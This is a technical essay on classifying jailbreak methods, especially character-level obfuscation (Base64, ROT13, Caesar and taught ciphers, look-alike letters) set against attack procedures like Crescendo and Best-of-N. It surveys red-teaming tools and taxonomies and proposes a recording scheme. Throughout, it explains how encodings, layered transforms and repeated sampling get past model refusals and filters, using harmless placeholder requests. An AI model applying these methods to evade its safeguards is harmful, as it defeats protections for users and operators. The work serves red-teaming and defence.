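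A small experiment can use a much simpler scheme. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares seven open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on direct requests, role-play, hypothetical framing, instruction override and obfuscation. Its obfuscation category contains Base64, ROT13, `h3ll0`-style spelling, Pig Latin, separated letters and multilingual framing. This scheme is enough to compare broad styles of attack, but the defence tests used only ten obfuscation prompts for a category with six kinds of disguise, which is too few to show much about any one kind.

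*SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also classifies by dominant mechanism, but it sorts published attack methods rather than individual prompts. Its aims were to survey the field and choose 13 representative attacks for the paper's own tests. None of its seven types is for obfuscation. It puts CipherChat, a method for conversing with a model in cipher, among "flaw-based" attacks, which exploit weaknesses of particular models. The same type includes ArtPrompt, which uses pictures made of text characters, and a method based on translation. Methods that reorder text or insert separators are "shuffle-based", and Crescendo is "multi-round".

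By analogy with CipherChat, the Base64 greeting would be classified as flaw-based. The reversed greeting, `!dlrow ,olleH`, would be classified as shuffle-based, even though both can get past the same word filter and a short program can decode either.

"Flaw-based" isn't a very informative label, since every successful jailbreak exploits some flaw. Xu, Hu and colleagues give gaps in pretraining data as an example of a flaw, but this fits Base64 poorly because the success of Base64 attacks is usually attributed to a gap in safety training.

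The seven types are also based on different criteria. "LLM-based" describes what writes the prompt, while "multi-round" describes how the exchange is organised. An automated Crescendo attack uses a second language model over several turns, so it could fit either type. The researchers' comparison table avoids this problem and is more informative for testers than the types, because it records several properties of each method separately. For instance, CipherChat needs no feedback from the target and produces fewer than ten prompt variants per goal, whereas Crescendo needs feedback and produces more than 100.

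### Several labels for one conversation

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, needed a taxonomy for labelling real attack conversations, which often combine several techniques. They had 48 master's students spend two-hour sessions attacking a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Italian and English. The students produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, and the researchers labelled each one with every technique they found in it.

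Their taxonomy has seven families, one of which is Encoding & Obfuscation. Base64 comes under Linguistic Encoding in that family, together with emojis, other scripts and languages that are rare in training data. Crescendo matches Incremental Poisoning, in the Data Poisoning family. Data poisoning usually means tampering with training data, but here it means planting misleading or harmful material in the conversation. The Crescendo conversation that ends in Base64 would therefore get both labels, and nobody would have to choose the dominant technique. However, the labels apply to the whole conversation, so they don't show which message contained the encoding.

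Some boundaries within the family are unclear. Giarrusso and colleagues put look-alike letters under Surface Obfuscation but also give Cyrillic look-alikes as an example of Linguistic Encoding, so `hellо` with a Cyrillic "о" fits both. The family also includes paraphrase, which leaves the characters readable and hides the meaning in different words.

Of the 139 conversations with a technique from Encoding & Obfuscation, 13 (9.4%) succeeded, the lowest rate of the seven families. Conversations with no technique succeeded 6.4% of the time (7 of 110), and the difference could easily be chance. The family rates also overlap heavily. The category counts add up to 2,457, or about 1.8 per conversation, so many of the 139 conversations probably contained other techniques too. A small model may also have failed to decode some of the obfuscated text.

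The researchers also tested whether the taxonomy helps a model detect jailbreaks. They gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 conversations in which a jailbreak had succeeded, and asked it to name the technique or answer "benign". GPT-5 recognised 60 of the attacks (65.9%) without the taxonomy in its instructions and 71 (78.0%) with it. With the taxonomy, it recognised 13 attacks it had previously missed and missed 2 it had previously recognised, an imbalance that chance alone would rarely produce.

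But all 91 conversations were attacks, so the experiment can't show whether giving the detector a long list of jailbreak techniques made it more likely to flag everything, including harmless Base64. Giarrusso and colleagues consider false alarms less serious than missed attacks, though most flags may be false in a service where attacks are rare.

In another test, GPT-5 had to identify the techniques likely to make the model comply in its next reply. With the taxonomy, its average recall (the share of correct labels it found) rose from 0.22 to 0.26 for the seven families and from 0.14 to 0.20 for the techniques one level below. The taxonomy helped GPT-5 notice that something was wrong more than it helped GPT-5 identify the techniques. These averages cover all the techniques, so they don't show how well GPT-5 identified obfuscation.

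The three more detailed schemes place the earlier disguises of `hello` in quite different categories. "Probably" marks a placement based on a definition rather than a named example.

| Disguise | Jailbreak 0.7 | Giarrusso and colleagues | Xu, Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| `aGVsbG8=` (Base64) | Encoding Abuse | Linguistic Encoding | Probably flaw-based |
| `khoor` (Caesar cipher) | Probably Encoding Abuse | Probably Linguistic Encoding | Flaw-based, like CipherChat |
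| `hellо` (with a Cyrillic "о") | Perturbation | Surface Obfuscation or Linguistic Encoding | Probably shuffle-based |
| `hel[ZWSP]lo` (with a zero-width space) | Encoding Abuse | Probably Token Splitting | Probably shuffle-based |
| `h-e-l-l-o` | Perturbation | Token Splitting | Shuffle-based |

Only Giarrusso and colleagues group all five in one family. A success rate for "encoding" in one scheme may therefore cover different disguises from a success rate for "obfuscation" in another.

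### The disguise as a separate part

PyRIT is Microsoft's open-source red-teaming toolkit for building and running attacks, so its categories are the parts of a program. Microsoft names five main components: prompts, attacks, converters, targets and scoring. A converter changes a prompt into another form. An attack combines the other components and runs the whole procedure. Testers can stack converters and swap most components.

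A tester can send the prompt "Hello, world!" in Base64 by combining it with a Base64 converter and an attack that sends one message. To send it within a Crescendo conversation instead, the tester keeps the converter and replaces the attack. Both choices remain visible in the setup, and nobody has to write a separate program for each pair of converter and attack.

"Converter" describes a component's position in the workflow, so the term covers much more than obfuscation. According to Microsoft, a converter can turn a prompt into a Word document, rephrase it in a hundred ways or place its text on an image. Some converters use a language model to do this. Readers can't tell whether a result filed under "converter" involved disguised characters unless the result also includes the converter's name.

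The security company HiddenLayer's Adversarial Prompt Engineering (APE) taxonomy, which is meant to help security teams describe hostile prompts, separates the techniques in a prompt from the attacker's objectives. The same technique may serve many objectives. *About the APE Taxonomy* explains that an analyst can see the techniques in the interaction but usually has to infer the objective from the context and from what the system does.

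An attacker may use Base64 to hide a forbidden question or an instruction to an email assistant. An analyst would record the same technique in both cases, but the objective in the first is what HiddenLayer calls a content policy violation, while in the second it might be unauthorised tool use.

HiddenLayer's first list of objectives was less consistent, with "input or output filter evasion" next to data leakage and toxic output. Lu (2026), in *Updating HiddenLayer's APE Taxonomy*, argues that evading a filter is usually a step toward another objective. The June 2026 revision replaced the flat list with three kinds of impact, on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and put more specific objectives under each. Filter evasion is not among the new objectives that Lu lists.

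The revision also removed ASCII-Art and Attack Concatenation as standalone techniques. Lu says that some entries were too broad, not well enough motivated or better treated as subtypes, but doesn't say which reason applied to these two. Dropping Attack Concatenation makes sense if analysts can tag a prompt with several techniques, because the tags already show that the attacker combined them. Lu notes that many real prompts combine techniques, and the new website highlights the part of each example that uses the technique being described.

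Unlike PyRIT, APE doesn't separate transforms from complete procedures. Lu's examples of techniques include output encoding, role-play and Crescendo, all at the same level. The taxonomy therefore classifies obfuscation as a method rather than an aim, but doesn't specify whether it is an attack in its own right.

### The same encoding in two places

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue gives defenders a shared name and number for each attack technique. Base64 appears under two of these techniques. Under LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054), MITRE lists obfuscation as one of nine common strategies and gives Base64 as an example. Crescendo is another of the nine. Under *LLM Prompt Obfuscation* (AML.T0068), MITRE lists Base64 and ROT13 as ways to hide text from guardrails and people.

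The entries overlap but describe different aspects of an attack. LLM Jailbreak covers getting the model to ignore its safeguards. LLM Prompt Obfuscation covers concealment, including text in the same colour as its background and instructions inside an image's metadata. An attacker can do either without the other. For example, a role-play jailbreak in plain English conceals nothing, and white text on a white page may contain an instruction that safety training doesn't forbid. A user who sends a disguised forbidden request is arguably doing both, so an analyst could reasonably record both entry numbers.

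MITRE defines its obfuscation entry in terms of prompt injections and retrieved content, so it is not entirely clear whether the entry covers a user who types a Base64 request into a chatbot. Willison's definition of prompt injection excludes this case, while OWASP's includes it. Two careful analysts could therefore classify the same message under one MITRE entry or two.

Garak, an open-source program that scans language models for weaknesses, also includes Base64 both as probes and as a buff. A probe is a test with its own prompts and its own way of judging the result. A buff changes what other probes send. Garak's *Buffs* explains that this allows existing tests to be translated or paraphrased without rewriting them.

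This duplication is useful because a probe gives every user the same ready-made test of one encoding, while a buff lets a tester add that encoding to tests of something else. The results file only needs to record which of them ran.

There are also two sorts of Base64 probe, which measure different things. The older one prompts the model to repeat the decoded text, while the newer one tests whether the model acts on it. If the hidden text is "Say hello in French", the older probe would count a reply containing that sentence as a success, and the newer one would count "Bonjour". A positive result from the older probe shows that the model can read Base64 and that no filter stopped the exchange. Only the newer probe comes close to testing for a jailbreak, so a report that gives both results as "Base64 success" would confuse decoding an instruction with complying with it.

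The newer probes define the encoding as a separate object, which the program inserts into a standard set of instructions telling the model to decode the text and follow it. Those instructions could influence the model even without an encoding. Garak's quoted-printable probe can serve as a control because this email encoding leaves ordinary English letters unchanged, so the hidden instruction remains readable. Comparing its result with the Base64 result on the same instructions would give some idea of the effect of disguising the text.

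The number of probes is a poor guide to the number of obfuscation methods. The scanner has separate probes for Base16 and hexadecimal, which are the same encoding and differ here only in letter case. The older Base64 probe uses four encoding functions, all of which turn "Hello, world!" into the same visible string.

### Encodings and conversations on one list

Companies that sell testing tools often put everything a user can select on one list. Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* distinguishes plugins, which generate the harmful requests, from strategies, which determine how to deliver them. It lists Base64 as a "static" strategy and Crescendo as a "multi-turn" one. The list also includes an option for rerunning tests that previously failed, which isn't an attack method.

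Promptfoo's list works better as a guide for choosing strategies on a limited budget than as a taxonomy. It shows each strategy's relative cost and how much it is supposed to raise the success rate. Base64 is rated low-cost, with an increase of 20–30%, and Crescendo high-cost, with 70–90%. But the list gives the same 20–30% to eleven static strategies, including Base64, Morse code, ROT13, look-alike letters and speech recordings. Models differ so much in their ability to read these that the figures look more like rough guidance than separate measurements.

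Promptfoo users can combine strategies by listing them under an option called "layer", and the tool applies them in order. Base64 followed by ROT13 turns "Hello, world!" into `FTIfoT8fVUqipzkxVD==`, while the reverse order gives `VXJ5eWIsIGpiZXlxIQ==`. A report of the result should therefore include the steps in order as well as the name "layer". Promptfoo also has a ready-made multi-turn strategy called Goblin, which sometimes switches to an encoding during the conversation. Its results count as multi-turn even when a message is encoded.

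DeepTeam, an open-source tool from Confident AI, separates vulnerabilities (the failures a tester is looking for) from attacks, and sorts the attacks by number of turns. Its 22 single-turn attacks include Base64, ROT13 and `h3ll0`-style spelling, and its five multi-turn attacks include Crescendo. Confident AI's *The LLM Red Teaming Framework* describes attacks as enhancing a baseline probe, so Base64 works as a transform even though the tool calls it an attack. The list has no entry for using Base64 within a Crescendo conversation.

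Tools that sort attacks by number of turns differ on Tree of Attacks, a method that explores branching variations of a prompt. Promptfoo lists it as single-turn, while DeepTeam and Microsoft list it as multi-turn. The difference seems to depend on whether a series of attempts counts as a conversation. If each variation goes to the target in a new session, earlier exchanges can't affect the model's answer, and the attack is single-turn with many attempts.

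PyRIT also has a menu of this kind. Microsoft's *Foundry Scenarios* describes a ready-made series of tests with 25 strategies in three levels of difficulty. The 20 easy strategies, including Base64, are mostly encodings and other changes to the text, and Crescendo is one of four difficult ones. When a tester combines Crescendo with encodings, however, PyRIT runs Crescendo as the attack and applies the encodings in sequence as converters. So a tool can offer attacks and converters in one flat list but still keep them separate when it runs them.

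Microsoft's published example also includes the same kind of request without the encoding as a baseline, so a tester can see whether Base64 changed anything. Its scoring is less helpful for obfuscation because a language model checks only whether the response is a refusal, so a confused reply may count as a successful attack.

### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Main use | Base64 message alone | Base64 with another technique |
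|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak 0.7 | Reproducible benchmarks | Encoding Abuse | The dominant technique decides; no place if neither dominates or the attack is multi-turn |
| *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* | Comparing broad styles of attack | Obfuscation Attack | No category for combinations |
| Xu, Hu and colleagues | Surveying published methods | Probably flaw-based | The dominant mechanism decides |
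| Giarrusso and colleagues | Labelling conversations and helping detectors | Linguistic Encoding | A label for each technique |
| PyRIT components | Building attacks | Converter, with an attack that sends it | The same converter with a different attack |
| PyRIT Foundry scenario | Ready-made tests | Easy strategy | An attack and an ordered list of converters |
| APE | Describing hostile prompts | Technique, separate from the objective | Several techniques |
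| ATLAS | Cataloguing attacker behaviour | LLM Jailbreak, LLM Prompt Obfuscation or both | One or both entries, with no separate number for Crescendo |
| garak | Scanning models | Probe | Buff applied to another probe |
| Promptfoo | Choosing tests by cost and expected success | Static strategy | Ordered steps under "layer" |
| DeepTeam | Testing for particular vulnerabilities | Single-turn attack | No entry for the pair |

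## Deciding whether a method is an attack or a reusable technique

People use "Base64" to mean both a rule for rewriting text, which is a reusable technique, and the act of sending a model a request rewritten by that rule, which is an attack. A taxonomy that separates the two can list the rule once and still record every attack that uses it. This seems the better choice for character-level obfuscation, although it makes records longer and labels harder to agree on.

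### What goes in and what comes out

A transform takes text and returns text:

*T*: text → text

It may need a setting as well, such as the number of places by which a Caesar cipher moves each letter. An attack takes an objective, a target and a budget, and returns a conversation:

*A*: (objective, target, budget) → conversation

The budget is the number of messages or attempts the attacker can afford. The conversation contains what the attacker sent and what the target replied, and a judge uses it to decide whether the attacker met the objective. (If the attacker starts again several times, the attack returns several conversations.)

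Suppose a tester wants a model to produce a greeting and writes the request "Say hello". The Base64 transform only converts this request to `U2F5IGhlbGxv`. To make an attack out of it, the tester has to send the string to a model, collect the reply and decide whether to stop. The simplest attack sends the string once and stops regardless of the reply, which adds so little to the transform that the difference is easy to miss.

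The difference affects how a tester combines methods. A tester can chain transforms because each one outputs text that the next can take as input. An attack produces a conversation, so a tester who wants to encode part of a Crescendo attack has to put the transform inside the attack and choose which messages it applies to.

Role-play templates also fit the definition of a transform, because they take the text of a request and return the same request with a story around it. If Base64 isn't an attack by itself, neither is a role-play template, and a scheme that lists role-play as an attack but Base64 as a modifier needs another reason for treating them differently. Lasso Security's *A Standardization Guide to Prompt Injection* defines a technique broadly enough to include both, as a deliberate change or addition to a prompt that is meant to make the attacker's intent more likely to succeed.

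### Why Base64 might deserve its own attack entry

An encoded request sometimes works without a persona or a conversation, as Base64 did against GPT-4 in tests by Wei and colleagues. A catalogue of attacks that left out encoding would therefore look incomplete.

The whole procedure of encoding a request and sending it is what worked, so a catalogue can record it as an attack containing a single technique. Even this standard example of a standalone encoding arguably contains two techniques, though, because the prompt also asked for the answer in Base64. Wei and colleagues found that encoding the request mattered more than encoding the answer, but that doing both was by far the most effective.

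A single identifier is also easier to use than a record with several parts. A tester can put it in a bug report, a developer can use it to search for earlier cases, and a manager can count cases over time. CrowdStrike, a security company, gives the methods in its taxonomy structured identifiers for this kind of cataloguing and testing.

But a technique can also have an identifier, so this is an argument for a separate attack entry only if one label is enough to describe the finding. According to Lu, the single label "prompt injection" was not enough, because it had come to describe delivery, behaviour, intent, impact and technique all at once, which made it useful shorthand but a poor basis for red teaming.

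CrowdStrike's *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods* has more than 220 named techniques, and in July CrowdStrike (2026) announced 18 more. Few people can remember a list that long, so the company groups the techniques into broad classes, one of which covers encoding, look-alike letters and other ways of obscuring an instruction.

The best argument for separate entries is that each distinct weakness should have its own test. A model may refuse a request in Base64 but answer the same one in Morse code, so a single test for "obfuscation" could miss the failure. Huang (2024) provides some evidence for this in *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, which tested 20 transforms one at a time on 320 harmful requests, using Claude and GPT-4o models. Many of the transforms did poorly alone, but on every model, the share of requests for which at least one transform worked was much higher than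 the share for any single transform. Huang concludes that new transforms often exploit different weaknesses from the known ones, in which case developers might need a separate defence for each.

Twenty attempts would succeed more often than one even if all the transforms exploited the same weakness. If each had an independent 10% chance of working on a given request, at least one would work 88% of the time. Huang set the models to give their most probable reply, which removes most of the randomness from the replies, but which of the twenty transforms works can still be fairly arbitrary. His result is a good reason to test many transforms, but it doesn't establish that each exploits a different weakness. A tester can also test every variant of a technique separately without classifying each one as an attack.

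### Why it may work better as a reusable part

Base64 is not tied to any particular objective, and people often paste it into chatbots for harmless reasons. HiddenLayer's *Introducing a Taxonomy of Adversarial Prompt Engineering* acknowledges that prompts without malicious intent may fall into its categories.

The lack of an objective distinguishes a character-level transform from a goal, but it doesn't show that the transform is a technique rather than an attack. Crescendo is an attack, and it has no objective of its own either, since an attacker can use it to pursue almost anything. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI systems, scores jailbreaks partly by how easily an attacker can redirect them to other subjects. The difference is that Crescendo includes a way of interacting with a target, and a transform doesn't.

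A stronger argument is that a transform works inside other attacks with its rule unchanged. *h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) presents a small programming language built on this idea. Each program is a chain of text-to-text functions, including Base64, ciphers, translation and role-play templates. A program doesn't contain a particular request, so a tester can apply it to any request. A separate search writes new programs and scores them against a target. Doumbouya and colleagues call a program an attack, but it takes text and returns text, so by the definitions above it is a technique or a chain of techniques.

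The same rule may have a different effect inside another attack. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choio and colleagues, 2026) tested all 132 ordered pairs of 12 ways of rewriting a prompt, on 520 harmful requests and three older models. The 12 included symbol-based obfuscation, a cipher, translation and fictional framing. A pair counted as a success if both changes were still recognisable in the final prompt and the pair worked more often than either change alone. Only 5% to 14% of the pairs met both conditions, depending on the model, and no pair consistently improved results on all three.

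Even those figures may overstate the benefit of combining methods, because any improvement counted, however small, and some of the 132 pairs would come out ahead by luck. Fictional framing also succeeded 47% to 70% of the time by itself, so pairing a weak method with it looked like a large gain even though most of the success came from the framing.

Obfuscation did especially badly as the first step. Most pairs that began with it produced no prompt in which both changes were still visible. This is partly due to the set-up, since Bugnot and colleagues used a language model for each rewrite, and a model asked to paraphrase text full of stray symbols may remove them. A fixed rule such as ROT13 would not remove anything. But the order would still matter, because a paraphraser can do little with a request already in Base64, whereas a finished paraphrase is easy to encode.

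This seems to conflict with Doumbouya and colleagues' finding that success tended to rise with the number of parts in a program. The likely explanation is that their search built new programs from ones that had already worked, while Bugnot and colleagues tried every pair. Anyone compiling a catalogue can therefore expect to find some useful combinations among a great many useless ones.

### Counting the combinations

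Huang's paper gives a formal account of how transforms combine. He requires each transform to be reversible, so that for every encoding *f* there is a decoding *f*⁻¹ with

*f*⁻¹(*f*(*s*)) = *s*

for any text *s*. (He tolerates small losses, such as capital letters.) A program can then encode and decode a whole chain without human help.

Take two harmless transforms, the three-place Caesar cipher and the reversed alphabet, and apply them to `hello`:

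| Order | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Caesar, then reversed alphabet | `khoor` | `pslli` |
| Reversed alphabet, then Caesar | `svool` | `vyrro` |

The same two rules produce different strings, as Base64 and ROT13 do, and decoding has to undo the last step first. If *g*(*s*) = *f*₂(*f*₁(*s*)), then

*g*⁻¹(*t*) = *f*₁⁻¹(*f*₂⁻¹(*t*))

To recover `hello` from `pslli`, the reader reverses the alphabet, which gives `khoor`, and then moves each letter back three places. Doing these steps in the opposite order gives `mpiif` and then `nkrru`.

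The number of possible chains grows quickly with length. Twenty transforms give 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs of different transforms and 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ordered triples. A catalogue that listed all of these and the 20 single transforms would have 7,240 entries, not counting combinations with a conversation or a role-play.

Many of these entries would be duplicates. Applying ROT13 and the reversed alphabet to `hello` gives `fibby` in either order. Reversing the letters of each word in "Hello, world!" and then the order of the words gives `!dlrow ,olleH`, the same result as reversing the whole string. Base64 removes the spaces between words, so reversing the word order afterwards does nothing. Huang rules out some pointless orders, for instance by applying Base64 only after any changes to words, but thousands of valid chains remain.

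Substitution ciphers with a free choice of key are harder to classify by transform, because there are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to assign the 26 letters to one another and each is technically a different transform.

Defenders of separate entries can reply that the curator needs only twenty entries, one for each transform, and can ignore the other 7,220. That works until a tester reports a finding that used two transforms. If the scheme allows only one label per finding, the curator must then add an entry for the pair, leave the finding out, or file it under one transform and lose the record of the other.

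Automated search makes this a practical problem. Doumbouya and colleagues' system generated 15,891 new programs, of which 2,656 had an estimated success rate of at least 40%. The search scored each program on only five requests, so 40% means two successes. A program with a true success rate of 20% would score at least 40% about 26% of the time, so some of the 2,656 are probably much less effective than estimated. Even if the estimates were accurate, listing every one of these programs in a catalogue would not be useful.

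The same experiments show why a list of named techniques is useful. When the researchers gave the search only two generic building blocks, from which it could in principle construct any transform, its best 20 programs averaged under 70% success even after 80 rounds. With named parts such as Base64 available, the best search method passed 80% by the tenth round. The researchers also found that slightly different versions of a technique can have very different success rates, so testers need to record a technique's settings as well as its name to make a result reproducible.

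### Random respelling and repeated sampling

Best-of-N jailbreaking is a borderline case between a transform and an attack. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) describes a program that takes a harmful request, changes its characters at random, sends the result to the target and has another model grade the reply. The changes include scrambled letters and random capitals, so `hello` might become `hlElo`. The program repeats this with new random changes until a reply counts as harmful or it has made *N* attempts.

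Each respelling is a transform, because a program can produce it without contacting the target. The loop that sends the versions, checks the replies and determines when to stop is an attack. The replies don't affect the next respelling, so an attacker could write all *N* versions in advance and send the whole list, with the same chance of at least one success but more wasted messages.

Respelling and repeated attempts both contribute to the result. Over 500 attempts, respelled requests succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as plain ones, depending on the model. But Hughes and colleagues found no pattern in which respellings worked on which requests. When they sent a successful text prompt again, it produced a harmful reply only about 30% of the time. They attribute the gains to the variety respelling adds to the input, not to any particular change. Listing `hlElo` or any other individual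 respelling in a catalogue would therefore be pointless.

The entry for the attack does need a budget, because the success rate depends so heavily on *N*. Hughes and colleagues fitted the formula

−ln(success rate) = *aN*^(−*b*)

where *a* and *b* depend on the model. With *a* = 3 and *b* = 0.3, chosen here for illustration, the success rate is 5% for one attempt, 47% for 100 and 83% for 10,000. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that real success rates follow such a clean curve, so extrapolating from small budgets to large ones is risky. More attempts can never make a single success less likely, though, whatever the curve.

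Repeated sampling can be used with methods other than respelling. Huang's automated attack draws 25 random chains of transforms for each request and counts a success if any chain works. Hughes and colleagues also put a many-shot prefix of invented exchanges before the request. The prefix alone succeeded on 6.3% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but adding it to the search reduced the attempts needed to reach 74% success from 6,000 to 274. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a best-of-N attack as an encoding paired with a search, which fits all of these cases if "encoding" includes any way of turning a request into a prompt.

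Sampling may also account for much of the success of attacks that appear more sophisticated. In PAIR, a second language model revises the prompt based on the target's replies. *LIAR* (2024) attributes most of PAIR's success in a test against GPT-3.5 to drawing several first drafts. The paper presents a rival method, so this conclusion may be biased, but it is easy to check by giving PAIR the same number of drafts and no revisions.

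### Four questions for a new method

Someone deciding where a new method belongs can ask these questions:

1. Does it need a request from elsewhere? A transform can't do anything until someone has written the text it is to change. Crescendo starts from an objective and writes its own messages.
2. Does it use the target's replies, either to choose the next message or to decide whether to try again? If so, at least part of it is an attack.
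3. Can a tester insert it unchanged into another attack? If so, that part is a technique.
4. Does it share a weakness and a fix with an existing entry? If so, it belongs beneath that entry as a variant.

If a method gets mixed answers, it usually has more than one part, and the tester should ask the questions again about each part. The question about weaknesses is the hardest to answer. Zhou, Sun and Meng, in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, criticise existing taxonomies for sorting jailbreaks by how they manipulate the prompt and neglecting the underlying mechanism. The criticism is fair, but outsiders often have to guess at the mechanism. They can more easily check whether the defence that stops the existing entry also stops the new method.

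Here is how four methods come out:

| Method | Needs a written request? | Uses replies? | Fits unchanged into another attack? | Shares a weakness and a fix? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROT13 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, with other well-known ciphers | Variant of obfuscation |
| Cipher taught in the prompt | Yes | No | Yes, with its explanation | Weakness probably, fix only partly | Separate variant of obfuscation |
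| Random respelling with repeated sampling | Yes | Yes, to decide when to stop | The respelling does | The respelling does, with other misspellings | Respelling is a variant of obfuscation; the search is an attack |
| Crescendo with an encoded message | Only for the encoding | Yes, in Crescendo | The encoding does | Both parts already have entries | Crescendo attack containing an encoding; no new entry |

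ROT13 is straightforward, because a decoder that handles Caesar ciphers handles it as well.

*Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (2024) introduced a method that invents a random code and teaches it to the model within the prompt. Earlier attacks used fixed ciphers that the target had to know already. A fixed set of decoders can't catch a taught cipher, so the fix differs from the one for ROT13, even if the main model's refusals fail for the same reason. That difference justifies a separate variant for taught ciphers, but one variant is enough for all 4 × 10²⁶ keys.

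It is simpler to treat the explanation as part of the cipher technique, because the target can't read the enciphered text without it. The explanation could also count as a separate technique, since a prompt can teach a model other things by example. If the attacker draws a new key after each failure, the record should also include the repeated search.

As the table shows, the answers differ for the random respelling transform and for Best-of-N, which applies it repeatedly. A tester who sends one randomly respelled request has used only the transform, in a one-message attack. A tester who sends a thousand respelled versions and reports the one that worked has used Best-of-N, even if the bug report contains only the successful string.

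In the Crescendo example, either part could occur without the other. The combination would need a new entry only if a defender couldn't predict its behavior from the two existing entries.

### One family with variants beneath it

These answers point to a hybrid scheme. The catalogue lists character-level obfuscation once, as a family of techniques with variants such as standard encodings, look-alike letters and taught ciphers. It lists attack procedures separately, and each attack record names one procedure and any techniques used. For example, a Base64 request sent once is recorded as a single-message attack with one technique, while Crescendo with an encoded message is recorded as a Crescendo attack with the same technique.

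Listing transforms separately from attack procedures keeps the catalogue small. Twenty transforms and five attack procedures need 25 entries. If a tester can use up to three different transforms in any order, those entries can be combined to describe 36,205 attacks, including the five without any transform.

Parts of the scheme already exist. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Taxonomy* nests techniques under strategies and strategies under categories, and HiddenLayer designed its taxonomy assuming that prompts would often combine techniques. Zhu and colleagues tested 19 cipher jailbreaks separately and also analysed them as a group. Nesting gives Base64 a place in the taxonomy but doesn't show how to record a prompt that combines it with role-play. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* has a separate class for mixed attacks, which avoids having to choose one class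 for each mixture but gives the same label to mixtures that may have nothing in common.

The hybrid is harder to apply consistently because two people must agree on a whole set of labels instead of one. If they agree on each of three techniques 90% of the time, independently, they agree on all three only 73% of the time. An auditor who needs reproducible categories might reasonably prefer a scheme with one label per prompt, even though it has to exclude many combinations.

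Totals also become harder to interpret, because one attack can count under several techniques and the counts no longer add up to the number of attacks. The family heading also makes it easy to quote a single success rate for "obfuscation", which would average encodings that the model reads fluently with ciphers that it can't read. To avoid this, testers have to report each variant separately, which takes more attempts.

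A separate attack entry is still justified when the method includes its own way of choosing or repeating messages, as Best-of-N does, or when the attacker needs a different kind of access, such as the ability to submit tokens directly.

A combination can also get an entry if it clearly works better than its parts on more than one model and the fixes for the parts don't stop it. Bugnot and colleagues' results suggest that few pairs of simple transforms would qualify. Pairing a transform with a search may be more promising for an attacker, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that some of these combinations succeeded far more often than their parts put together.

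Some combinations of techniques will turn up so often that people want a short name for them. The catalogue can give such a combination its own identifier, as long as the entry lists the procedure, the techniques and their order. A tester can then cite one identifier in a bug report, and a colleague who searches for a component technique, such as Base64, can still find that report.

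## Recording and scoring attacks that combine techniques

If a catalogue lists procedures and techniques separately, the record of each finding has to show how the attacker combined them. The procedure's name isn't enough, because different versions can share it. The original version of Crescendo, for example, allows up to ten rounds per conversation, while *PsychoPass* allows eight and *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), a paper on multi-turn jailbreaking, allows five. A model could resist one of these versions and fail against another.

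### A record of one attack

Here is an invented record of a Crescendo conversation with a Caesar cipher and a harmless placeholder objective.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Objective | OBJ-01, a placeholder: "Say hello" |
| Techniques, in order | 1. Crescendo, to write each message. 2. Caesar cipher, three places, on the last message only (`Say hello` becomes `Vdb khoor`) |
| Turn structure | Multi-turn and adaptive; at most 8 turns and 2 backtracks per conversation; name and version of the attacking model |
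| Entry point | The user's message, sent through the programming interface; no control over the system prompt or the model's earlier replies |
| Safeguard layer tested | The whole service: input filter, main model and output filter |
| Target version | Model name and dated version, system prompt, sampling settings, date of the test |
| Attempts | 20 conversations; 131 messages, of which backtracking removed 17 |
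| Judge | Name and version, the exact question it answers, and its error rates on plain and enciphered attacks |
| Outcome | 4 blocked, 3 refused, 8 misread, 5 complied |

The techniques field has to show which messages the cipher changes. Microsoft's example of Crescendo with a Caesar cipher and a character swap doesn't specify whether the cipher changes every message or only some. This matters because a model that has to decode the whole conversation has more chances to lose track of it.

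Messages and conversations need separate counts. *PsychoPass* saves only the conversation that remains after backtracking. That suits its purpose of studying the path of a conversation, but a count of attempts from such a log would miss messages that the model had refused. In the invented record, the count would be 114 messages instead of 131.

Procedures such as Crescendo also have internal parts that testers can change. Zhang and colleagues describe each multi-turn attack by its strategy, its methods for writing prompts, revising them, and evaluating replies, and its rule for retrying or moving on. Their version of Crescendo retries when the judge scores a reply 1 on a five-level scale. A stricter or more lenient judge would therefore change the course of the attack as well as its score.

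The summary record should link to the full log. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, lists the minimum that an auditor needs. This includes the benchmark's version and evaluator settings, and a log of prompts and responses with timestamps, model version and attack configuration. Without such detail, later researchers often can't correct a faulty comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because the existing logs didn't have enough detail to reanalyze.

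### Four outcomes behind one success rate

An attempt is blocked if a filter stops the request or the answer, and refused if the model itself declines. It is misread if the model answers a different request or can't make sense of the text. It counts as complied if the answer provides what the objective asked for. (A tester can grade the quality of that answer separately, since a jailbreak may reduce it.)

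A reply such as "I can't help with encoded messages" is a refusal, but it doesn't show whether the model decoded the request, so the tester should mark the decoding as unknown. Some services display the same apology when a filter blocks a request and when the model refuses it. An outside tester then has to record "blocked or refused", because a guess would credit one safeguard without evidence.

These invented results, from 100 enciphered requests to each of three systems, show what a single rate leaves out:

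| System | Blocked | Refused | Misread | Complied | "Successes" if the judge only looks for refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 90 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 15 | 80 | 5 | 85 |

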